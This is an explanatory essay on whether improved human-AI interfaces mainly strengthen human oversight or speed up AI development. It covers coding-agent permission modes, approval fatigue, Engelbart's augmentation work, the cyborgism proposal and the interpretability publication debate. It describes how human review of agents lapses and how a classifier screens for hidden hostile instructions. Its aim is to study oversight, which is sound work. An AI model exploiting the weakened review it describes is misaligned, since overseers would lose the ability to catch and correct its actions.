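# Do better human-AI interfaces advance AI capabilities or human oversight?

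## What a human-AI interface is, and what the two labels mean

A human-AI interface is everything between a person and an AI model that determines what the person sees, can ask for, must approve and can undo. It includes the screen and the text box, but also parts people seldom think of as interface, such as a rule that makes a program stop before it deletes a file, or a log of what the program did overnight. The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions.

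People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether improving interfaces belongs with the effort to keep AI under human control or with the effort to build more powerful AI. A clearer display of an AI system's work may help a person catch its mistakes, but it may also help an engineer at an AI company finish a stronger system sooner.

### One model, four interfaces

In this example, a programmer's billing software rounds some invoices wrongly, and a language model can fix the fault. The model stays the same throughout, and only the interface changes.

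With code completion, the model works inside the programmer's text editor. As the programmer types, the model's guess at the next few lines appears in grey after the cursor. The guess is usually short enough to read at a glance, and the programmer either accepts it with a key press or keeps typing. Undoing an accepted guess means deleting a few lines. The programmer still has to find the faulty calculation, because completion only helps where they are already writing.

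In a chat window, the programmer describes the fault, pastes in the relevant code and reads an explanation with a suggested replacement. They decide what to ask next and what to copy back. A plain chat model cannot access the billing software, so the programmer has nothing to undo until they copy code into it, but the model works only from what the programmer thought to include.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs code and works through a software task with little step-by-step direction. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the programmer reviews each proposed action and allows or refuses it. The programmer can usually reverse an approved edit through version control, the record of earlier versions that software teams keep, but cannot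 recall data that an approved command has already sent to another computer. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the programmer makes much of the decision at the start. The agent reads the code and writes a plan, which the programmer can rewrite. In most sessions, the agent cannot edit the software until the programmer approves the plan.

An agent can also report only when it has finished. Copilot coding agent, from the software hosting company GitHub, works this way. The programmer assigns it the rounding fault and does other work in the meantime. The agent makes its changes in a separate temporary environment, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes for people to inspect, and requests a review. The programmer sees the finished proposal, the saved steps that led to it and a log of the session. They can comment and send the agent back to revise the proposal, or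 reject it. The agent cannot merge its work into the main software, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it. When GitHub (2025) extended the agent to changes that a person had already begun, it kept the agent's work separate, so the person's own version stays unchanged until they merge the agent's proposal. Unmerged work is therefore easy to discard, but it is harder to judge because one decision now covers the whole job.

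As programmers move from completion to the background agent, they make fewer decisions, and each decision covers more work. But the interface that involves the programmer least can leave the most complete record. GitHub says that choices made in a session with an assistant in the editor are lost unless the programmer saves them, while the background agent records every step in the project's history. GitHub is promoting its own product here, and a log helps only if somebody reads it.

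### Capabilities progress and oversight progress

Capabilities progress means that AI systems can do more, or that more capable systems arrive sooner. Oversight progress means that people get better at noticing, understanding and correcting what an AI system does.

Interfaces mostly fall under the "arrive sooner" part of the capabilities definition. A new review screen doesn't add to what a model can do, but it counts as capabilities progress if the engineers who train models use it and finish the next model earlier. Oversight progress means that people get better at overseeing models. For example, oversight has improved if a model makes as many mistakes as before and its users catch twice as many of them. A new model that makes half as many mistakes is not in itself oversight progress, because nobody has become better at overseeing it.

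Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer definitions precise enough to measure. They write the verifiability of a coding agent's work as

V(H, C) = E[A(s, y\*)]

Here H is the person, C is the coding agent, s is the person's judgment of an output and y\* is the correct judgment. A is a measure of agreement between the two judgments, such as accuracy, and E is the average over many tasks. In the paper's similar measure of steerability, a person intervenes partway through a task, and the researcher compares what the agent does next with what the intervention should have produced. Verifiability roughly matches the noticing and understanding parts of the definition of oversight progress, and steerability matches the correcting part.

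When A is plain accuracy, the verifiability formula can give a high score to a reviewer who checks nothing. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 changes right and a reviewer approves all of them unread. The reviewer's judgment is correct 95 times, for a score of 0.95. If the agent gets 99 right instead, the score rises to 0.99, though the reviewer still catches no errors. Measuring oversight requires counting how many wrong outputs the person rejects. It also requires a separate count of the good outputs the person rejects, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

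Wang and colleagues want these measures to make coding agents more useful. They argue that the main limit on the agents' practical usefulness is shifting from what the agents can solve to how well people can communicate with, supervise and trust them. A product team that cared only about sales and a safety team that cared only about catching errors could both adopt their whole program.

### A stronger model, a better interface, more permission

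Suppose a company announces that its coding agent now finishes jobs that used to need constant attention. The model may have become stronger and can now solve problems it used to fail. The interface may have improved, helping the programmer give clearer instructions and spot mistakes earlier. Or the company may have let the agent do more without asking. The programmer might notice little difference between these cases, but their consequences for oversight are very different.

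Claude Code shows how permission can change while the model stays the same. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the default at the time as deliberately conservative because the agent needed approval for every file it wrote and every shell command it ran. Anthropic then released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to follow hostile instructions hidden in something the agent read. Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual starting mode in the terminal. A programmer could use the same model before and after the switch and make far fewer decisions.

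Another model now does a task that the programmer used to do. The programmer has not become better at checking the agent, and the agent's own model has not become more capable. Anthropic describes its permission modes as different tradeoffs between convenience and oversight, and warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It also treats permission as separate from isolation, which limits what an action can reach once it runs. A cautious user can therefore grant more permission under stricter isolation.

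Permission is part of the interface, since the interface includes what a person must approve. It needs separate discussion because it can work against the rest of the interface. A display that explains a proposed change helps a person decide whether to approve it, but the person no longer makes that decision if a setting skips the approval. Companies can market both the display and the setting as a smoother experience.

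In real products, these changes also tend to happen together. Anthropic does not support auto mode on older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, so a user who wants the extra permission must also use a newer model. Measuring the effect of an interface by itself requires changing the interface while keeping the model and its permissions fixed.

### The augmentation tradition

The idea of designing computers around their users' judgment is much older than language models. It is called augmentation, which means using tools to increase what a person can do rather than to replace the person. James Landay drew on this tradition in Stanford HAI's *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2019), where he argued that people's relationship with AI depends as much on its interface as on its underlying capabilities.

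In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours making six sets of speech measurements comparable, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He knew that a sample of one proved little, but his record suggested a division of labor in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between.

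Much of Licklider's complaint about existing computers was that getting access to them took too long. He imagined a commander directing a battle who would state the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer and wait until next week for a computer to do a 47-second calculation. He also wanted computers that could work from goals, as people do when they instruct one another, instead of from lists of steps. An agent that accepts the instruction "fix the rounding fault" is close to what he had in mind.

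Two of Licklider's remarks fit less easily with enthusiasm for such agents. He did not call a system symbiosis if its designers had automated all they could and left the rest to people, because those people were "there more to help than to be helped." A programmer who spends the day approving an agent's actions without understanding them would fit that description. He also expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and that the fruitful period before then might last 10 years or 500.

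Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research program. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and find solutions. With augmentation, a person might understand a problem faster or better, find solutions sooner or find better ones, or make progress on a problem that had been too complex before.

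The thing to improve, for Engelbart, was a system with a trained human in it. He named its parts:

- **Human:** the person, with their native senses, mind and muscles.
- **Language:** the concepts a person uses to model the world, and the symbols attached to them.
- **Artifacts:** physical objects, computers included, that people use to handle materials and symbols.
- **Methodology:** the procedures and strategies by which a person organizes work toward a goal.
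- **Training:** the practice that brings a person's skill with the other means to the point where it works.

Engelbart insisted on studying these parts together because a change in one spreads to the rest. His team demonstrated this by making a tool worse, tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. He then asked how record-keeping, and with it commerce and government, would have developed if all pencils had been that heavy.

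Engineers already used the phrase "man-machine interface" for the boundary between a person and a complex machine. Engelbart adopted the phrase, but his system includes much more than that boundary. In the billing example, the review screen is an artifact, the rule that a second programmer must approve the agent's change is methodology, and knowing how a plausible fix tends to go wrong comes from training. A company that improves only the screen has changed one part of the system, and people may catch no more errors than before.

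Decades later, in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) still had to explain that augmentation was different from automation. He also objected to judging tools by how easy they are to use. A tricycle is easier for a beginner than a bicycle, he observed, but learning to ride a bicycle has enormous benefits. By that reasoning, an interface that demands less of its user is not necessarily better.

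### Bootstrapping

Engelbart chose to augment computer programmers first. He gave nine reasons, several of them practical. For instance, programs have an unambiguous form that a computer can process, and it is easy to test whether a program works. The ninth reason was that building augmentation tools required a lot of programming, so tools that improved programming would speed up the building of further tools.

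He recommended that four to six people work on ways to improve their own programming, using each improvement while making the next. He called this positive feedback, and described one of the groups in his plan as lifting itself by its bootstraps. He expected the people involved to see any real gain easily, without sophisticated measurement. He thought they should bring in more science only if nothing obvious had appeared after about a year.

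By 1968 the plan had led to a working laboratory, which Engelbart and English (1968) described in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*. Twelve display stations shared one computer, and each had a keyboard and a new pointing device, the mouse. The researchers were their own experimental subjects. They wrote their programs, plans and reports on the system, and their job was to develop tools that would make them better at that same job. Engelbart and English acknowledged that the result would suit teams that build computer systems, and hoped that other fields could adopt it later.

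In his 2003 talk, Engelbart described the same strategy as three layers. An organization does its main work (A), improves how it does that work (B), and improves how it makes those improvements (C). Money spent on C raises the return on B, which raises the return on A, so the gains multiply.

Both sides of the present dispute can find support in these texts. When Engelbart demonstrated his system in public in 1968, his listed goals included better and faster solutions, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. Someone who sees interfaces as oversight can cite Licklider's account, in which people set the criteria and judge what the equipment contributes, or a fictional scene in the 1962 report in which a computer called the Clerk checks a researcher's argument for inconsistencies and weak points. The ninth reason supports those who see interfaces as an accelerant. It would describe a company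 whose engineers use its current model to build the next one if "augmentation research" were changed to "AI research."

Each of these readings goes slightly beyond the original text. Licklider wanted computers to help people control complex situations such as battles, and the computer did not itself need oversight. Engelbart's loop produced better tools for thinking, and it would produce stronger AI only if the people using those tools were building AI. At an AI company, the AI does need oversight and the people using it are building its successor, so aims that were compatible in the 1960s can now conflict.

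### Why the label matters

Some funders want to support differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so they have to decide whether a project is protective or dangerous. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) warns that funding increasingly depends on such judgments and that poor definitions could lead funders to create more problems than they solve. His examples show how these judgments differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies that reduce risk and should be pursued vigorously. Bostrom also recommended getting superintelligence early to help against other dangers, but Nielsen suspects few people would now count it as protective. Nielsen has also met well-informed people who find devices that connect brains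 to computers obviously defensive, and others who find them obviously offensive.

The label also affects what safety researchers publish. A researcher who finds a better way to steer a model has good reason to share it if it mostly helps people who check AI systems. If it would help engineers at AI companies more, publishing it could leave less time for safety work, so the researcher has a reason to withhold it or share it with only a few people.

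Inside companies, the label determines what counts as safety work. A company that classifies its agent's review screen as safety work can report a growing safety effort without showing that users catch more errors. But if it classifies all such tools as product development, staff would have to use sales to justify a tool that does help people catch errors.

There are three main views. The first is that better interfaces advance oversight, because people can correct only what they can see and understand. Cyborgism, a proposal for people to steer language models closely through specialized tools, falls under this view. The second is that better interfaces advance capabilities, because they make people more productive, including those who build stronger AI. The third is that a single improvement can do both, and that we can tell which effect is larger only by measuring how much the improvement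 helps people catch errors and how much it speeds up AI development.

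## The case that better interfaces strengthen oversight

People who see better interfaces as oversight progress can make their case in four steps.

1. People do the overseeing, and they have limited attention.
2. A person can correct a fault only if they can see it and have some way to change it.
3. The interface determines what the person can see and change, and it influences where their attention goes.
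4. A better interface therefore lets the same people notice and correct more faults, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a programmer has one hour a day to review an agent's changes and needs six minutes to understand each one, so they can check ten. If a clearer display cuts the time to three minutes, they can check twenty, or check the same ten more carefully. This doubles their capacity for oversight without changing the model, but it may still not be enough. If the agent starts producing twice as many changes, the programmer will be able to check only the same share as before.

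### Attention, sight and the power to act

Anthropic's data on its own coding agent offer some support for the first step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that review can become habitual. But most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, and Anthropic was arguing for a mode that removes the prompts. A test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. People blocked about 17 percent of them early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, according to the software website Hyrax's account of Anthropic's figures.

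*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, so that their actions can make a real difference, and epistemic access, so that they know enough about the situation and how to respond. They also need self-control, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task, and they must want to do the job properly. An interface can supply much of the causal power and epistemic access, and it can help with attention. It can do little to make an overseer want to do the job properly if they are paid by the number of approvals.

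For the third step, the Anthropic figures show that users who approve nearly every prompt reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, according to Hyrax. This suggests that people look harder when the interface presents a whole plan than when it presents one command at a time. The evidence is weak because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a person may reject one without finding an error.

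In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature that gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether they made any difference.

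That doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and the team used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact was a problem with the oversight arrangement and that no interface could fix it. By "interface" they mean roughly the screen. On the wider definition, the missing connection between the tutors and the assistant was itself a fault in the interface. Using that definition makes the third step almost true by definition, but a company that improves only its review screen can then claim much less from that step. The study also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught.

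Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call better tooling necessary but insufficient. They want interfaces that prompt reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or that group related actions so that a person can judge them together. But a wrong explanation can mislead reviewers, and no interface fully eliminates the fatigue of a long session, so employers also have to provide breaks, rotation and time to practice the work without AI.

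### Interface design as an alignment problem

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Linus Lee, who builds experimental interfaces for AI, argues that interface design is part of this effort because interfaces matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand. Lee says a person without the right interface to a superhuman intelligence is as powerless as a mathematician without modern notation, because both lack the vocabulary to express what they want and understand what comes back. Lee doubts that chat is the right interface and imagines software that would let people zoom in on a question or drag an idea to someone else.

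In *Unlocking progress* (2024), Lee adds that if a pilot cannot steer precisely, even the fastest jet will only reach the wrong destination sooner. Lee also calls interface an under-invested common good because new designs are hard to create and even harder to defend against competitors. If Lee is right, the market will supply too few new designs, which is a reason for funders to support them.

The notation example only partly supports Lee's case, because better notation helped mathematicians produce more mathematics as well as check proofs. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) helps separate these benefits by dividing the interface's work into three parts: agreeing on what to produce, agreeing on how to produce it, and helping the user verify and understand the result. In the billing example, the first part would help the programmer state which invoices to round and in which direction. The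 second would let them choose how the agent repairs the calculation, and the third might show every invoice whose total changes. The third part is plainly oversight, while the first mostly helps the programmer get what they want, whatever that is. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) focuses on the third part and argues that alignment needs it as well as better algorithms.

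### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (Dupuis and janus, 2023) makes a more radical proposal, which is to speed up alignment research by giving researchers much closer control over language models. Dupuis is an independent AI safety researcher, and janus is the pseudonym of a writer who has experimented extensively with language models. Their proposal was partly a response to OpenAI's plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems while people mostly supervised.

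The argument depends on the difference between a base model and an agent. A base model has learned only to predict how a text continues. It can continue a physics lecture or a quarrel equally well, and it has no goal of its own in either. Companies usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. According to the argument, this training moves the model toward being an agent, a system that pursues its own goals with little human help.

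A base model makes a poor research assistant. It does not work toward a goal, it loses track of long documents, it has no information about its current situation beyond the text it is given, and its output is erratic. A company would try to fix these flaws, but Dupuis and janus see fixing them as supplying the missing capabilities of a dangerous autonomous agent, which shortens the time left for safety work. They also expect little benefit, because by the time an automated assistant became useful for research, somebody would be close to building an agent that could take power from people. An AI that only answers questions would not avoid the problem, because answering hard questions well requires nearly all the same capabilities.

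One proposal is to leave the base model as it is and have a person supply what it lacks. The model's erratic output then becomes useful, because a researcher looking for one new idea needs only the best of many attempts and can throw away the rest. The makers of a public chatbot have to worry about its worst answers instead.

Companies have since built the agents that the authors hoped to avoid, and Anthropic now promotes Claude Opus 5 as a model that users can leave running for hours on large tasks. Researchers can no longer prevent such agents by refusing to improve them. The narrower claim, that close human steering produces better oversight than delegation, still stands.

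### Steering by selection

An agent's preferences continually steer its thinking toward its goals. If a researcher delegates part of a project to an agent, those preferences influence the project's direction, and nobody can observe them from outside. Dupuis and janus believe that a base model has no such preferences, so when a person works closely with one, "the human is the only one steering." They call this pairing, in which only the person's preferences direct the thinking, a "cyborg."

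They offer Loom, which janus built, as a model. It displays text as a tree. The user asks for several continuations of a passage, reads them side by side, picks one and asks for several more from there. Earlier branches stay available, so the user can return to any point and go another way.

Loom's design grew out of janus's experience with AI Dungeon, a text game that gave the public access to GPT-3 in 2020. The first continuation was usually far worse than the best of several, and the game could not store alternatives. So janus wrote a program that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations. After getting direct access to the model, janus built Loom. Janus generates between a few and about 100 continuations, chooses one, and branches again within about a paragraph. The largest resulting tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest single path was about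 300 pages. Much of the time, janus wrote almost nothing and steered the text by choosing among continuations.

Choosing one of *N* continuations gives a person at most log₂ *N* bits of control over the text, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among eight continuations gives at most three bits and a choice among 64 gives at most six, so reading eight times as much text at each step only doubles that maximum. But the bits add up over successive choices, and hundreds of choices can take a story almost anywhere. This fits janus's report of being able to control any feature of the text, but only a limited number at a time.

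The testimony is thin evidence about research, as janus acknowledges. GPT-3 was too weak to help much with alignment directly, but long exposure taught janus how such models behave. For example, janus wrote in 2020 about getting better answers by having a model reason step by step, about two years before the technique became widely known. Janus concludes from such cases that cyborgs are "the most powerful human overseers", since people who can predict a model closely will notice when it does something odd. This claim is about oversight in the strict sense, but it rests mostly on one enthusiast's account.

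### Who is steering?

In the comments on the post, AI safety researcher David Krueger said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Dupuis agreed that this was important and asked whether the problem was any worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a person in the loop. Dupuis's whole aim was to find arrangements in which the person stays fully in control, and Dupuis conceded that this depended critically on a way to recognize control, which the project did not yet have.

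Another commenter expected failure to look more like a new set of goals that neither person nor machine had before than like a struggle between them. Yet another said the claim about steering is false without conditions, because the model also shapes the path at every step. Janus's testimony gives this some support. When janus was looking for a better interface, a character in a generated story described a "Loom of Time", and another branch produced an operating manual for it. By janus's account, the text followed the puzzle janus had in mind, but janus did not choose or foresee the form of the answer.

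A commenter who had used similar tools described no longer feeling a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and being hurt by things that characters said. In reply, janus said that the experience was familiar and that janus had designed interfaces to produce it, on the principle that a good interface should be "invisible." But janus found that seeing many continuations at once makes the experience less immersive, because each one then looks like an arbitrary choice.

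An overseer needs some independence from the system they judge. Faas and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish a person who forms a judgment independently from one whose judgment is partly shaped by the system's picture of the situation. An interface that merges a person's thinking with a model's may give them finer control but make it harder to notice when the model has misled them. Loom's side-by-side display, by contrast, helps oversight because it keeps the alternatives in view.

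### Why alignment should gain more, and how the plan could fail

Cyborgism is protective only if it helps alignment research more than capabilities research. Dupuis and janus hope it will. They describe alignment research as wordy and philosophical, while capabilities research advances mostly by trial and error with quick feedback, so a tool for exploring ideas should help alignment research more. They would also try to keep the tools within the alignment community by avoiding public demonstrations and products that work out of the box, and by restricting access if that wasn't enough.

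Both reasons are fragile, as their proponents largely acknowledge. They note that capabilities researchers might also gain a lot from thinking better. They expect good alignment research to eventually look more like capabilities research, which would shrink the advantage as the field matured. They also expect the best tools to be the hardest to keep secret, because everyone will want them.

They list three ways in which the plan could fail:

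- **It may not help.** Most of the evidence is anecdotal, and the authors hope for new kinds of thinking that may prove impossible. They could also waste years on tools that nobody needs.
- **It may improve capabilities directly.** Most ways of making an AI system more useful also make it more like an agent. The authors compare this to a missile, which a better aiming device can improve only so far before the designer is tempted to let the missile steer itself. Records of how people steer a model would be valuable for training an agent to replace them.
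- **Others may use the tools.** Whatever speeds up alignment researchers may speed up capabilities researchers too. The authors call this the weakest link in their plan and say they must be ready to abandon a line of work, or the entire project, if the risk grows too great.

The danger of training on steering records is immediate because janus recommends collecting interaction data and training personal models on it. The authors acknowledge that this work could slide into ordinary capabilities research if done carelessly. A tool built to give humans control can thus end up supplying training data for models that work without it.

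### A short period that may matter a great deal

Some commenters doubted that cyborgs could keep up with agents at all. They appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the part of a job that nobody can speed up. If a person can delegate a share *p* of the work to a machine that does it instantly, the greatest possible speedup is

S = 1 / (1 − p)

A person who delegates half their work to an AI can finish at most twice as fast, and one who delegates 90 percent at most ten times as fast, because the person's own share soon becomes the slow part. A system without a person doesn't have this limit. One commenter said they would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50 percent. Another replied that people should still build tools to stay involved for as long as possible. A third pointed out that this limit also restricts the damage a misaligned cyborg could do.

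Writers who took up cyborgism soon after the post developed this worry into a theory about timing. They divide the automation of any field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing or make the results worse. Chess and go have passed through all three. Fields will move between periods at different times, so it matters whether AI research reaches its AI period before or after alignment research does.

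On this theory, cyborg periods may be short but very important. During them, people will have more power than before and a better understanding of what advanced AI is like, and they will probably make the key decisions about deploying it. Afterward, it may be too late to change course. Using these periods well takes preparation, including good interfaces and practice working in teams of humans and AIs.

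Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied a similar idea to software in February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports him saying that engineers and AI together currently beat either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief." He cited chess, where a person checking a computer's moves could beat the computer alone 15 to 20 years ago but no longer can.

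Chess may be a poor guide to oversight, however. Everyone agrees on what winning at chess means, so a person who no longer improves the moves has nothing left to contribute. An overseer may also have to decide whether the AI is pursuing the right goal, which a person can still help with after they stop improving its performance. But they must understand what the AI is doing, which may become harder as its abilities move further beyond theirs.

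### Claims that need evidence

The second of the four steps is nearly true by definition, since nobody can deliberately correct a fault they can neither detect nor affect. The other three are empirical claims, and each needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Limited attention restricts oversight | Counts of planted errors that the same reviewers catch as the volume of work and the length of the session grow |
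| Better interfaces improve oversight with the same model | Trials that randomly assign the interface, keep the model and its permissions fixed, and count both the bad outputs and the good outputs that people reject |
| The person steers the pair | Trials that give several people the same model and different secret targets, then check whether strangers can match each finished text to its target more often than when software picks the branches at random |
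| Close work with a model makes better overseers | Comparisons of experienced users with other researchers at predicting a model's behavior and spotting planted oddities |
| Alignment research gains more than capabilities research | Measured speedups from the same tool in both kinds of work, and records of who adopts it |
| The cyborg period is short and pivotal | Repeated comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams in each field as models improve, and case studies of whether decisions made in that period proved hard to reverse |

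## The case that better interfaces accelerate AI development

The argument that better interfaces advance AI capabilities has five steps. It starts from the problem that other people can use the tools too, which Dupuis and janus called the weakest link in their own plan.

1. People do AI research with software. They write code, run experiments and read the results.
2. A tool that saves them time lets them complete more research.
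3. A useful tool spreads to everyone who can benefit from it, whatever they are trying to build.
4. Far more people and money go into capabilities than into safety.
5. The main effect of a general tool is therefore faster capabilities progress, even if its designers wanted better oversight.

Engelbart relied on the second step when he chose to augment programmers first. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) asserts the fourth step without figures, though few people would dispute it.

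The fifth step sounds worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 50 on safety, and a tool makes each of them 10 percent more productive. Capabilities research gains the equivalent of 100 people and safety research gains the equivalent of five, but the ratio between them is still 20 to 1. Let W be the capabilities work that remains before AI becomes dangerous, and let c and s be the speeds of capabilities and safety research. The safety work finished by then is

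S = s × W / c

If a tool speeds up capabilities research by a factor of a and safety research by a factor of b, the amount of safety research done before AI reaches a given capability level changes by a factor of b/a. A tool that speeds up both equally leaves that amount unchanged. A tool does harm if it speeds up capabilities research more, or if safety also depends on things the tool does not speed up, such as passing laws. For example, if capabilities research goes 10% faster, lawmakers who would have had ten years have about nine.

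### Engineering over philosophy

In *Take 2* (2022), Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, gives reasons to expect both kinds of harm. Steiner had long assumed that tools for building safe AI would not help much, because people could work out what they want from AI faster by thinking about it directly. Steiner changed position after realizing that a research tool can be useful as a better autocomplete, literature search or code assistant, without being a trustworthy artificial scientist. Steiner now considers it legitimate for some people to build such tools and direct them toward alignment research.

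But these tools also serve people with other aims. Steiner argues that whoever improves them makes them available sooner for everyone, even if the developer keeps the underlying model private. Steiner thinks popular tools are much more likely to favor engineering over philosophy across society than to mostly help people make philosophical progress. Alignment would then gain less than capabilities, to the extent that it depends on philosophical questions such as what we should want from AI. Everything would also happen faster, leaving people less time to react.

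Steiner offers this as a guess without defending it at length, but there is a good reason to believe it. A tool that produces many candidates helps most when people can easily discard the bad ones. An engineer can run a program that a model has written and often learn within minutes whether it works, but nobody can test an argument about what an AI system should value this way.

Dupuis and janus hoped to find tools that would favor alignment research instead, but they expected whatever they built to have uses in both fields. The developer behind *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* is more confident that alignment would gain more from an interface that helps people read and write with a model. Capabilities work consists mostly of coding, the developer argues, and engineers already have good coding tools. The developer also thinks that poor interfaces hide what models can do, and expresses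 the resulting delay in public understanding as

discourse lag = model capability × (amplification by the best possible interface − amplification by the current interface)

On this account, releasing a better interface shows people how powerful existing models already are, so governments and researchers can respond sooner.

Leake replied that a demonstration of AI's power also encourages people to build more of it, and that one reckless builder may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Leake accepted that others would eventually discover what good interfaces make possible, but thought that keeping the tools among safety researchers would delay this. The developer conceded part of this argument. Good tools let people experiment, and their discoveries can end up in later models. For example, janus and other early users found that a model gave better answers when it reasoned step by step, and about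 four years later OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason this way. Their discovery is evidence that working closely with a model can help capabilities as well as oversight.

Writing tools and coding tools have also become less distinct. An engineer who uses a coding agent writes instructions and reads reports, so an interface that improves reading and writing now improves much of software engineering.

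### Profit and delegation

A tool can also speed up capabilities without any AI researcher using it. If an interface makes AI more reliable in use, more customers will pay for AI, and companies can spend the extra revenue on computing power and staff for the next model. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI companies are missing out on customers because some financial and safety-critical businesses cannot set limits on AI's errors, and because the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions. He also says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage by explaining its models' decisions. A review tool that helped a bank's staff catch errors could open up the same markets.

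This effect is real but probably small for any one tool. If a better review screen raised a company's revenue by 2 percent and the company still spent the same share of revenue on research, its research budget would also rise by 2 percent. Its research would probably speed up by less than 2 percent, because each additional dollar tends to buy less progress than the one before.

Delegation may matter more. A person saves time by giving a job to an agent when

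r + m × d < t

A person saves time by delegating a job to an AI agent if the time spent reviewing the agent's work, plus the average time lost to missed errors, is less than the time the job takes by hand. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 40 minutes to review, with a 10 percent chance of missing an error that wastes 300 minutes. Delegating takes 70 minutes on average, so the person does the job. If a better interface cuts the review to 20 minutes and the chance of a missed error to 5 percent, delegating takes 35 minutes on average, so the person hands the job over.

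A better interface can improve oversight of each job while also increasing the number of jobs that agents do. If a team's missed errors fall from 10 to 5 per 100 jobs, but it delegates 300 jobs a month instead of 100, its total missed errors rise from 10 to 15 a month. If the team builds AI models, its next model also arrives sooner.

An interface can also make people comfortable delegating more without making them better at finding errors. Companies notice how much users are willing to delegate and design their products accordingly. Anthropic, for instance, cited how readily its users approve permission prompts as a reason for a mode that removes most of those prompts.

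### The dispute over interpretability tools

Safety researchers have already had a similar debate about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces its output. Like oversight interfaces, interpretability tools let people see what a model is doing, which might also help engineers improve it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supports interpretability research but argued in 2023 that researchers should not keep publishing all of it indefinitely. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and Mckernon, 2023) quotes his view that better understanding could plausibly help capabilities researchers a great deal. Soares did not think the field was close to such insights, but he expected that if it ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find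 serious capabilities improvements first. He wanted researchers from different organizations to share results privately, after promising not to use them to build stronger AI. He thought stopping the publication of direct capabilities research was much more important.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways in which the research could advance capabilities:

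- **Direct insight:** an attempt to make a model easier to understand also makes it more capable. They knew of no case.
- **Motivation:** a finding about how models work gives someone else an idea for a better one. They knew of two cases.
- **Faster iteration:** engineers use the tools to see what a model has learned, so they need less time for each round of changes.

Both known cases drew on induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. One was H3, a model design meant to process long texts with less computation. In a standard model, the computation needed to relate every word to every other grows with n², where n is the length of the text. In H3 it grows with n log n, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it. Earlier designs of this kind lacked a similar mechanism,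 and the discovery of induction heads helped researchers see what to add.

Hobbhahn and Chan took little comfort from the short list, because they thought a tool's potential to advance capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. On that view, the field might have done little harm only because its tools were still weak. Lucius, a researcher they consulted, thought proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, and that such knowledge could bring massive capability gains.

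Others thought the track record of interpretability research deserved more weight. Soares also asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. In the discussion that followed, one participant wrote that interpretability tools were the kind of debugging tools known to speed up capabilities work. A critic asked for one example of a state-of-the-art advance that had depended decisively on interpretability research. The critic argued that a conceivable effect was not evidence of a real one, and that the research had so far helped safety with almost no effect on general AI capabilities. Another participant offered Hyena, a successor to H3, but that design, though promising, had not produced a leading model.

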